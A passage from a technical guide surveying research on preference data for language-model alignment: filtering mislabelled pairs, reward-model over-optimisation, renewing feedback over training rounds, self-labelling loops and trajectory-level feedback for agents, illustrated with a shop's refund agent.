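1. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as an AI judge, labelled each prompt by task, difficulty and quality, while FsfairX scored both responses.
2. The researchers kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was not very easy, provided that the chosen response had the higher score.
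3. They dropped the quarter of the remaining pairs in each dataset whose chosen responses scored lowest. For Code-Preference-Pairs they kept only the top fifth, so that code would not dominate.
4. They removed duplicates, because TuluDPO and UltraFeedback overlap.

This left 170,000 pairs, 37 per cent fewer than TuluDPO, which had been the best single dataset. The average score rose slightly, but instruction following got worse. The filter had removed many requests for information and many reasoning problems. It is unclear how far the share of information requests fell, because the paper gives TuluDPO's share as 38 per cent in one place and 49 per cent in another. After filtering, it was 28.5 per cent.

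To repair this, the researchers added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, requiring only that the chosen response had the higher score. They then added 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with high-scoring responses but average-quality prompts. The final dataset is 30 per cent smaller than TuluDPO.

| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B: average of 14 tests | Llama: instruction following | Qwen 2.5 7B: average of 14 tests | Qwen: instruction following |
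|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.1 | 72.5 | 56.6 | 68.1 |
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 54.0 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 78.0 |
| First filter | 170,000 | 54.2 | 79.4 | 60.5 | 77.3 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 80.2 | 61.6 | 78.7 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.0 | 81.1 | 62.1 | 79.9 |

The final version also had the best average on six other models, while the first filter did worse than TuluDPO on two of them. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that filtering on prompt quality, reward or task alone is not enough.

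The comparison shows that a smaller dataset can be better, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from removing wrong labels. Some of the gain may come from UltraMix's wider mixture, which includes material from four datasets besides TuluDPO. Step 3 also raises the quality of the chosen responses, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found improves DPO even when every label is right. The last 3,000 pairs, 1.6 per cent of the data, account for 0.7 points on Llama, a surprisingly large effect that may partly be due to chance.

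### People guiding AI judges

The filters in UltraMix are only as reliable as FsfairX and the AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tried to improve the filters with a limited number of human labels. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People fully verified fewer than 500,000.

The process began with eight rounds of work on about a million pairs. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain. People then used these notes to label a gold set. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

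In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For each pair it got right with 90 per cent confidence, they retrieved only one. Several AI judges labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels, and the team combined their votes. The next reward model therefore had more training data on the kinds of pairs the last one got wrong.

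The team checked the remaining pairs without further human work. They trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs. A pair kept its label if the label matched the output of this model and that of either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the AI judges.

The team tested several ways of labelling against the gold set:

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
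|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures favour the methods that combine people and AI, because people also made the gold labels with the help of language models. The scores of reward models trained on each dataset are better evidence. The table gives their averages on reward-model benchmarks after eight rounds. A reward model trained on the starting data alone scored about 70.

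| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data did not improve the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising its score. An early version of the 8B reward model, trained on only 290,000 curated pairs (1.8 per cent of the set at that time), outperformed the best open 70B reward model.

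Human labelling alone helped little. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when labellers also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 when they also had search engines and language models. Each group labelled different pairs, and the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so only the 3.2-point gain is clearly larger than the others.

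The team also asked people to check the filter's decisions, and they agreed with 86 per cent of the labels it kept and 92 per cent of its reversals. When the team used an older 8B reward model as the filter, people agreed with only 57 per cent of the reversals. A developer who trusted that filter would correct 57 labels and introduce 43 errors with every 100 reversals.

The new reward model also produced a better policy. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four conversation tests after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with the older 8B reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while using the new 8B reward model instead raised it to 40.9. The new reward model had far more training data as well as cleaner labels, so cleaning doesn't explain the whole difference.

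### Pairs that help one model more than another

Both projects treat quality as a property of the pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that it also depends on the model in training. The direct way to measure a pair's value is to train the model with and without it and compare the results on separate validation pairs. That would take one training run per pair, so they use an approximation called the influence function:

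$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell_d$$

Here $\nabla \ell_d$ is the gradient of the loss on pair $d$, which lists how much the loss changes with each model weight, and $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average gradient over the validation pairs. The product is large and positive when weight changes that reduce the loss on pair $d$ also reduce it on the validation pairs.

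Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with moderate influence were better for training than those with the most or the least. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by their influence on a small Qwen model and a small Llama model, then continued DPO on each third separately. With the lowest third, the loss on 300 test pairs rose, and the models came to score the rejected responses above the chosen ones on average. With the highest third, the average gap between the two scores kept growing, but the test loss fell and then rose, because the models were widening the gap on a few pairs at the expense of many others. Only the middle third steadily improved both measures. The researchers attribute this to validation labels being imperfect too, so the pairs that match them most closely are not necessarily the best to train on.

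Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours even with a one-billion-parameter model. A cheaper method, LossDiff-IRM, takes five minutes and uses two measurements:

- **Loss difference.** The researchers train a second copy of the model on the validation pairs and measure how much lower its loss on a given pair is than the original's.
- **Reward margin.** This is the difference between the two scores inside DPO's loss. It is strongly negative when the model favours the rejected response.

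The method keeps a pair if each value is in the middle of its range. In tests on the two small models, 70 to 78 per cent of the pairs it selected were also selected by influence.

The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after DPO on UltraFeedback. The opponent is the same model before DPO, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
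| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% selected by LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Only the pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Selection by GPT-4 scores helped Llama but not Qwen, which fits the claim that a pair's value depends on the model. The sets that LossDiff-IRM selected also overlapped more within a model family than between families. This shows that the pairs ranked as useful differ between models, but it doesn't show that a pair which helps one model harms another. The last row suggests that most of the dropped pairs were not bad, since training on them alone still improved both models on this test.

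LossDiff-IRM needs validation pairs that represent what the developer wants, though it tolerates some errors in them. When the researchers reversed 10 to 40 per cent of the validation labels, results got worse but were often still better than those from training on the full dataset. On Llama, tightening the thresholds first improved performance and then reduced it, as the filter began to remove useful pairs. A developer who changes the underlying model should therefore keep the original dataset and repeat the selection instead of reusing the old selection.

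### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Another approach keeps the doubtful pairs and changes the loss. Pan and colleagues divide earlier methods into those that correct the loss for an estimated noise rate and those that drop examples with a high loss or unstable behaviour in training. For preference pairs, a simple correction puts the noise formula inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

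where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If 20 per cent of labels are wrong, a $\Delta$ of 2.20 now predicts the observed 74 per cent, so training can recover the true difference.

The correction also limits how much any one label can change the model. Suppose the model scores the rejected reply 4 points above the chosen one. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the pair changes the model, is 0.98 with the ordinary loss and 0.05 with the correction. That helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model learns very little from a pair on which it is badly wrong and most needs correcting.

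The correction depends on a good estimate of $\varepsilon$. Suppose 90 per cent of judges prefer one reply, and 10 per cent of labels are flipped. Then 82 per cent of labels will favour that reply. A loss that assumes 20 per cent noise can't predict more than 80 per cent, so training pushes the score difference up without limit.

Errors that follow a pattern cause worse problems than random ones. In the refusal cases above, only 26 per cent of labels favour the right reply. Correcting for 20 per cent random noise lowers the estimated true preference for that reply to 10 per cent and moves the score difference from −1.05 to −2.20, roughly doubling it in favour of the wrong reply.

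Pan and colleagues argue that noise in preference data usually varies from case to case, with more errors on complex or ambiguous prompts. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches the labelled responses with the reward model's predictions without using a single noise rate. The penalty for a match is higher when the texts differ in meaning or when the label differs from the predicted score. The method has to match only a fixed share of the data, so it leaves out the labels with the highest penalties. If nine similar refund replies have high ratings and a tenth has a low one, it will probably leave out the tenth.

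The SelectiveRM paper reports better results than existing methods and proves an upper limit on the reward model's true error. For partial matching, however, the limit covers only the examples that the method keeps, not the unusual cases it leaves out. SelectiveRM also relies on most similar examples having correct labels. If nine out of ten similar refusal examples are mislabelled, it is likely to discard the correctly labelled one.

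Changing the loss has a mixed record in general. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that, among reward models derived from Gemma 2 27B, every version with a modified loss scored lower on average than the one with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Not all of those modifications were designed for noise, and the team limits the conclusion to that model series. Still, the much larger gains from relabelling suggest improving the labels before changing the loss.

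### What a filter can remove by mistake

If a refund agent refuses every return after 30 days, its preference will conflict strongly with the label on the kettle pair because it hasn't learned the rule about damage. Its preference would conflict just as strongly with a wrong label. A filter that drops every pair with such a conflict removes both correct and wrong labels, and the agent keeps refusing customers with cracked kettles. Someone who reads the returns policy can tell which labels are correct, so the shop should have staff, or an AI judge with the policy in its prompt, review these pairs before deleting any.

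Rare cases are especially at risk of being filtered out. If claims for damaged goods make up 5 per cent of the shop's pairs before filtering and 2 per cent afterwards, the filter has probably removed valid pairs as well as errors. Djuhera and colleagues found the problem with their first filter by counting the remaining pairs of each type, which takes little work once the pairs have task labels.

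Discarding pairs can also remove minority preferences. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* followed written criteria for each pair, prioritised objective and uncontroversial cases, and discarded pairs they could not judge. The team acknowledges that this may miss minority preferences, and that some of the pairs its pipeline discarded were neither wrong nor useless.

A filter can also pass on its bias without changing any labels. Suppose people preferred the shorter reply in 400 of 1,000 pairs, and all their labels are right. A reward model biased towards longer replies contradicts 40 per cent of those 400 labels but only 10 per cent of the other 600. Removing the contradicted pairs leaves 240 that favour the shorter reply and 540 that favour the longer one, so the share favouring the shorter reply falls from 40 to 31 per cent. An AI judge with the same bias would rate the trained agent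 more highly, and the filter would seem to have worked. The shop should test the result on a gold set that people have labelled without help from the filter's model.

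## Renewing feedback as the model changes

Even a perfectly cleaned dataset covers only the kinds of replies the refund agent was writing when the shop collected the data. After some training, the agent may write replies with five apologies, and a reward model that learned to reward one or two will probably score them highly.

As the model changes, its responses no longer resemble those the reward model learned from, a problem called distribution shift. Training makes this worse than random drift would, because it pushes the model toward responses that score highly, and some of the highest scores are mistakes.

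### How over-optimisation develops

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labelling would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work instead and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised a policy against the smaller models, so they could compare a small model's score with the true score at every stage.

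They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The gain in true score, $R$, followed these curves:

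$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ describes how much the policy gains at first and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. The small model's own score keeps rising long after the peak, so it doesn't show when the true score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

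Selecting the highest-scoring responses favours those that the reward model overrates by chance, so true quality rises more slowly than the score. But if quality and errors both follow a normal distribution, true quality still rises, so random error alone can't explain why it eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range of the training data, like the five apologies.

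Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further from the reference model before quality fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data made a substantial difference, while training four times on the same data made none. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance. Penalising the policy for moving away from the reference model had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the true score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

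The simulated judge was perfectly consistent, and its scores were correct by definition. Real labels can differ from what people want, which is another source of over-optimisation that the experiment leaves out.

### What a larger first batch can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of each response as a random draw from a normal distribution and prove that, in standard deviations,

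$$\text{gain} \leq \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the divergence the policy is allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and tell us nothing about the rest. The best of many normal draws lies only slightly further above the average when there are more of them. If $pM$ is 1,000, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations. If it is a million, the limit is 5.4. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by 38 per cent.

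The formula also suggests how far to train, since the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. This limit is hard to use as a stopping rule for reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scorer and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest, with clean labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true score. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in $M$ only 57.1 per cent. This is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but the two logarithmic curves fit almost equally well for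 that model. With noisy labels, the fits were looser, between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent. The researchers added data by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so the curve also reflects the benefit of more varied requests. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

The proof assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in a single batch, before knowing anything about response quality. In later rounds, the pairs come from a policy that earlier labels have improved, so the limit need not apply. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work, but the slow growth within one batch is a reason to keep part of the labelling budget for later rounds.

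### One renewal cycle

For the shop, a renewal cycle could have five steps:

1. Sample several replies from the current agent to each of a few thousand recent customer messages.
2. Select the pairs that would teach the reward model most.
3. Have staff label them under the existing guideline.
4. Retrain the reward model on the old and new labels together, then train the agent against it.
5. Compare the new agent with the old one on a gold set.

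The second step, often called active selection, usually starts by looking for pairs of replies where the reward model is uncertain which is better. If the model gives reply A a 95 per cent chance of winning, a label will rarely add much information, whereas at 50 per cent either label is informative. But 50 per cent can also mean that the replies are equally good. Training several reward models on different samples of the data helps distinguish these cases. If three models each give 50 per cent, the pair is probably a near tie. If they give 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the average is the same, but the models disagree, and a label can resolve the disagreement.

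If the shop selected only pairs the reward model is uncertain about, it would miss the reply with five apologies, because the model is confident about that one. The shop should therefore also select replies that are unlike anything staff have labelled, or that training has made much more probable than they were under the reference model, and choose a third group at random. Of 600 new labels, it might use 300 for uncertain pairs, 150 for novel ones and 150 for random ones. Only the random group gives a fair estimate of how often the reward model is right, because the shop picked the others for being difficult or unusual.

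The gold set needs new items as well. If it contains only replies from the agent's first month, the reward model can still score perfectly on it while misjudging the agent's current replies.

### What repeated rounds achieve

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of renewal. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds gives

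$$R = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would produce 2.4 times that gain. The researchers did not test this prediction, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges. Each round added preferences over the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions.

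Fresh data helped even when the amount stayed the same. In the first round, the true score collapsed and became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, a reward model trained only on the newest batch kept the score positive. Pooling all four batches worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. But the pooled reward model had four times as many labels, and the experiment did not test collecting them all at the start, so it is unclear how much of the extra gain came from collecting them over four rounds.

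Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the supervised model was most reliable. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised in the second round and did not recover, with an average true score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Blending the weights from the start and end of the previous round gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

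This counts against Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped, but it doesn't refute the prediction. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps with a very weak penalty, so a round could go well past its peak before new labels arrived. Stopping each round earlier might preserve more of the gain. Until someone shows that it does, the shop should keep its supervised model and restart from it.

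Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The shop can't treat three rounds as a general limit, because these models were tiny and the simulated judge's preferences stayed fixed. A new returns policy or a new kind of product would make old labels out of date even if the agent stayed the same.

The shop could track how often the reward model agrees with staff on random new pairs, instead of renewing the feedback every month. If agreement was 80 per cent when the agent was launched and is now 65 per cent on 200 pairs, the fall is too large to be chance, and the shop needs another round of feedback. The first batch should be well above the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed. Later batches can be smaller because they add to the old data.

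### Fresh responses with old judgements

The word "online" causes confusion here, because researchers use it both for fresh responses and for fresh judgements.

| Arrangement | Responses | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, as in basic DPO | Old | Old |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model | Fresh | Predicted from old ones |
| Repeated batches | Fresh each round | Fresh each round |
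| Fully online feedback | Fresh throughout training | Fresh throughout training |

Fully online feedback keeps the judgements closest to the current policy. It needs a judge that is always available, which in practice means an AI judge, an automatic check or ratings from live users. Collecting feedback in repeated batches suits staff better because it leaves time to check the labels before the model learns from them.

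Fresh responses can help even without new judgements. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on simple artificial problems and on language models. Sampling from the current policy and scoring the samples with a fixed reward model generally beat imitating good responses from a fixed dataset. The advantage was greatest when the reference model rarely produced the best responses. As training makes these responses more likely, more of them appear in new samples, where training can reinforce them further. When the reference model already gives good responses often, imitation can be enough. Methods that explicitly lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO does, also helped, and combining them with fresh samples helped further.

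*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the difference through coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those a trained policy might give. Suppose the reference model refunds the kettle about half the time, refuses about half the time, and has a one-in-a-million chance of promising a free kitchen, while the dataset compares only refunds and refusals.

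| Policy | Refund | Refuse | Free kitchen | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | Almost never | 0.19 |
| B | 8% | 2% | 90% | 12.1 |

Both policies make a refund four times as probable as a refusal, so DPO's loss is the same for both. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so it would soon sample the free-kitchen response and penalise it heavily.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the reference model gives every possible response a reasonable probability. Reinforcement learning requires this only for responses that policies close to the reference model might give. Even that weaker condition can be hard to meet, because a policy with a small average divergence from the reference model can still make a few responses far more probable than the reference model does.

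They also propose a compromise, HyPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs with DPO's loss but calculates the penalty from samples of the current policy, which need no labels. HyPO did better than DPO at summarising Reddit posts and at general conversation. It would protect the shop against free kitchens, but the agent couldn't learn from it whether customers like a new style of apology, because nobody has judged one.

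### Mixing old and new responses

Pan and colleagues tested how much on-policy data DPO needs. They made 10 or 20 per cent of their UltraFeedback data on-policy by using the model's own responses as the rejected responses, and tried this with both strong and weak chosen responses.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval win rate | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8 | 58.6 |
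| Strong | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Strong | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Weak | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Weak | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6 | 56.2 |

A small share of on-policy data brought all of the benefit, and the win rate rose more than twice as much with strong chosen responses as with weak ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data increase the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones. However, truthfulness fell by about two points with the strong responses.

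The 4.9-point gain in win rate is larger than the 2.9 points Pan and colleagues gained in their earlier experiment by making every rejected response worse. Where a rejected response comes from may matter more than how bad it is, possibly because the model's own mistakes are the most important to train out. They did not go above 20 per cent on-policy data, citing reports that relying heavily on it can make training unstable. The experiment tested only fresh rejected responses, so it doesn't show what fresh chosen responses would add.

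### Models that label their own outputs

The cheapest way to renew feedback is to have the agent judge its own replies. Its labels contain no new facts about customers or the returns policy, because they come from the same weights as the replies. Training on these labels can still help if the agent recognises good replies more reliably than it writes them, since the training makes good replies more frequent. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of gain in a single round, when the small version of PaLM 2 provided the labels for training a model of the same size.

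How far the loop can improve the agent depends on the kind of mistakes the agent makes when judging its own replies. Suppose it gets 60 per cent of cases right. In each round it writes two replies to every message and picks one, and training makes its next replies match the ones it picked. When one reply is right and the other wrong, it picks the right one 80 per cent of the time. Its mistakes might be random, or they might all fall on late damage claims, which make up a fifth of the cases and on which it always picks the wrong reply.

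| Round | Random mistakes, all cases | Systematic mistakes, all cases | Systematic mistakes, late damage claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 36% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 13% |
| 3 | 93% | 80% | 2% |

After one round, the agent's overall results are the same whether the judge's mistakes are random or systematic. The agent then keeps improving if the mistakes are random but stops at about 80 per cent if they are systematic. In the systematic case, it gets most customers with a cracked kettle right at first but refuses nearly all of them by the third round, and more rounds would only make it refuse them more consistently. This is an idealised case, and a real judge makes both kinds of mistake.

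The loop also produces fewer useful pairs over time. At the start, 48 per cent of the pairs contain one right and one wrong reply. After three rounds with random mistakes, only 13 per cent do, so the agent can no longer learn from most comparisons which answer is correct. Responses also became less varied in Wolf and colleagues' runs that continued from the latest policy, and they suggest that this is why those runs failed. The runs stalled even though every round brought new labels from the true scorer, which a self-labelling loop doesn't have.

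A training loop needs no judge if it always treats a fixed set of expert replies as better than the model's latest ones, but the model can learn nothing more from this comparison once it writes like the experts.

Outside information can restart a stalled loop, even without a large batch of human labels. The shop could put the 90-day rule in the judge's prompt, check refund amounts against the order record, or have staff review 50 self-labelled pairs in each round. It should also count results separately for each type of case, because the overall figure in the example barely changes between the second and third rounds, while the agent loses almost all its remaining ability to handle late damage claims.

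## Giving feedback to agents that act over many steps

A staff member can judge a single reply about a kettle in half a minute, but judging how the refund agent handled the whole case means reading its trajectory, which can be very long. It may only be clear at the end whether the agent succeeded, and that one verdict has to serve as feedback on every action the agent took.

Suppose the agent handles the claim for the cracked kettle in ten steps. It reads the message, finds the customer's account and opens the order. At step 4 it applies the 30-day limit, although the limit for damaged goods is 90 days. It then looks for exceptions, checks the customer's past refunds, marks the claim as late, drafts a refusal, sends it and closes the case. Steps 5 to 10 would have been reasonable if the 30-day limit had applied.

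| Feedback | What it records | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | The case failed | All ten actions become less probable, including three correct ones |
| Step label | Step 4 was wrong | Applying the 30-day limit to damage becomes less probable, but nothing indicates what to do instead |
| Pair branching at step 4 | After the same three steps, applying the 90-day limit is better than applying the 30-day limit | Probability moves from the wrong limit to the right one |

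The advantage of branching follows from the loss. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, extend DPO to trajectories by adding up the scores of the individual actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \sum_t \beta \log \rho(h^c_t, a^c_t) - \sum_t \beta \log \rho(h^r_t, a^r_t) \Big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $h_t$ is what the agent has done and seen by then, and $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected trajectories. If the first three steps of both trajectories are identical, their terms cancel and only the later steps count. Separate attempts rarely match so closely, so an ordinary pair also trains the agent on accidental differences in how it looked up the order.

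Outcome labels can still work if the agent makes many attempts. The look-ups occur in both successes and failures, so the changes training makes to them roughly cancel, while the wrong limit occurs only in failures. This is harder with longer tasks. If each of the other nine steps goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, an attempt with the right limit succeeds 63 per cent of the time. With 49 other steps, that falls to 8 per cent, so training penalises most attempts with the right limit for mistakes in other steps.

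### Where the trajectories come from

Du and colleagues list four sources of trajectories for training agents: human experts, stronger models, the agent's own attempts, and groups of models playing different roles. Expert demonstrations are the most trusted. Stronger models produce more trajectories for less effort, but the best ones are expensive to run, so many developers let an open model explore and keep its successful attempts. Only the agent's own attempts contain its own mistakes, so they are a natural source of rejected trajectories.

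The OPPO AI Agent Team's *O-Researcher* (2026) filters trajectories for training a model to search the web and write research reports. The team collected 5,000 open-ended questions and had a group of models produce three trajectories for each. A program rejected trajectories with missing tool calls or broken formatting, those longer than 64,000 tokens, and those with fewer than ten reasoning steps or five tool calls. An AI judge then chose the best remaining trajectories based on coherence and use of evidence. Finally, people checked samples from each topic, and questions with bad samples went back for another attempt. About 3,500 examples remained.

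A trajectory of the maximum length is nearly 50,000 words and would take a person about three hours to read, so it makes sense that people saw only samples. The minimum length suits research, where short searches are often careless, but in the shop it would exclude a correct refund made in four steps and teach the agent to take unnecessary steps.

### Whole trajectories and branches

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), an early method for learning from trajectory preferences, on Llama 2 7B. The model first imitates expert trajectories, then attempts the same tasks itself. Whenever its attempt earns a different reward from the expert's, the two form a preference pair for DPO. The table shows average rewards out of 100 on a simulated shopping site, and on types of science experiments and household tasks that were not in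 training.

| Training | Shopping | Science experiments | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitating experts and its own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

The agent therefore learned something from failures that it did not learn from extra successes. But without expert trajectories to start from, ETO lowered the untrained model's shopping score from 17.9 to 12.5. Training the model to imitate its own successes first raised the score to 48.4, and adding ETO then raised it to 51.2. Repeating ETO also stopped helping after two rounds on shopping and science tasks, and after one on household tasks. Song and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting the fixed set of expert trajectories.

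They also tried pairs that branch at a single step, and these did worse. The shopping score fell to 8.3 with the settings that worked for whole trajectories, and was 62.8 with gentler ones, slightly below imitation alone. The researchers suspect, plausibly, that their labels for individual actions were inaccurate because they relied on the final reward. Suppose two actions at step 4 are equally good, and the agent completes the case 60 per cent of the time after either. If it runs each branch once, one will succeed and the other fail 48 per cent of the time, and the resulting label will be due to chance. If whoever completes the case succeeds 95 per cent of the time, this happens less than 10 per cent of the time.

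Agent Q reduced this problem by trying several branches and averaging the results. At each web page, the model proposed and ranked several actions, and a search procedure followed the promising ones to the end of the task. An action's value combined its average success rate with its rank, and two actions formed a preference pair if their values differed enough. On the simulated shopping site, training on these pairs raised the success rate only 0.9 percentage points above that of DPO on whole trajectories. The gain was larger when Llama 3 70B booked tables on OpenTable, a real website.

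| Training | Success on OpenTable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Imitating 600 of its own successful trajectories | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8% |
| Agent Q, with branching pairs | 81.7% |

Imitation accounts for more than three-quarters of the headline increase from 18.6 to 81.7 per cent, and branching for about ten points. Putta and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit on the shopping site to its shorter tasks, which averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 13.9 on OpenTable. With fewer steps, an outcome label already gives a fair idea of which action was responsible.

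In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) take a successful trajectory, restore the situation at a step partway through, and ask a stronger, 122-billion-parameter model for a different action. That model then continues to the end, and the environment records success or failure. When they compared separate attempts instead, 79 per cent of the pairs fell within the first fifth of the trajectory, because attempts soon diverge and later steps no longer start from the same situation. With restored situations, 56 per cent of the pairs fell in the second half.

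Training a 1.7-billion-parameter agent on these branching pairs with ordinary DPO raised success by 8 percentage points in a navigation game and by 16 in a puzzle game. The contrast with ETO's branching pairs suggests that label quality matters more than whether the pairs branch, but this is only a likely explanation because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

Ko and colleagues also address a gap in ordinary preference pairs, which contrast successes with failures but don't specify how to divide probability between two successful routes. For example, an agent that can find an order by its number or by the customer's email address should keep both options. Their method sets a target for the split. If the reference model takes the two routes 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the default setting aims for 67 and 33. Agents trained this way recovered most often when the researchers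 replaced one of their actions. The refund agent might similarly need a second route when a customer has lost her order number.

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) avoids running the environment by sampling the agent's next action at points in expert trajectories and building preference pairs for that single action. This improved small agents on tool use and web tasks. But the task is not continued from the sampled action, so it is unknown whether an action that differs from the expert's would also have worked.

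A check can also describe the mistake in words. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' *FBOS-RL* (2026), a program reports which constraint a travel plan breaks, and the model tries again with that report in its prompt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful corrections from the original request alone. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same number of attempts, this raised the best pass rate by a relative 8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 6 per cent for Qwen3 14B. These gains are fairly small, but the models also matched the ordinary method's best result with between a third and a half fewer attempts. A similar program could report to the refund agent that it had applied the change-of-mind limit to a damage report.

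### The environment as a source of feedback

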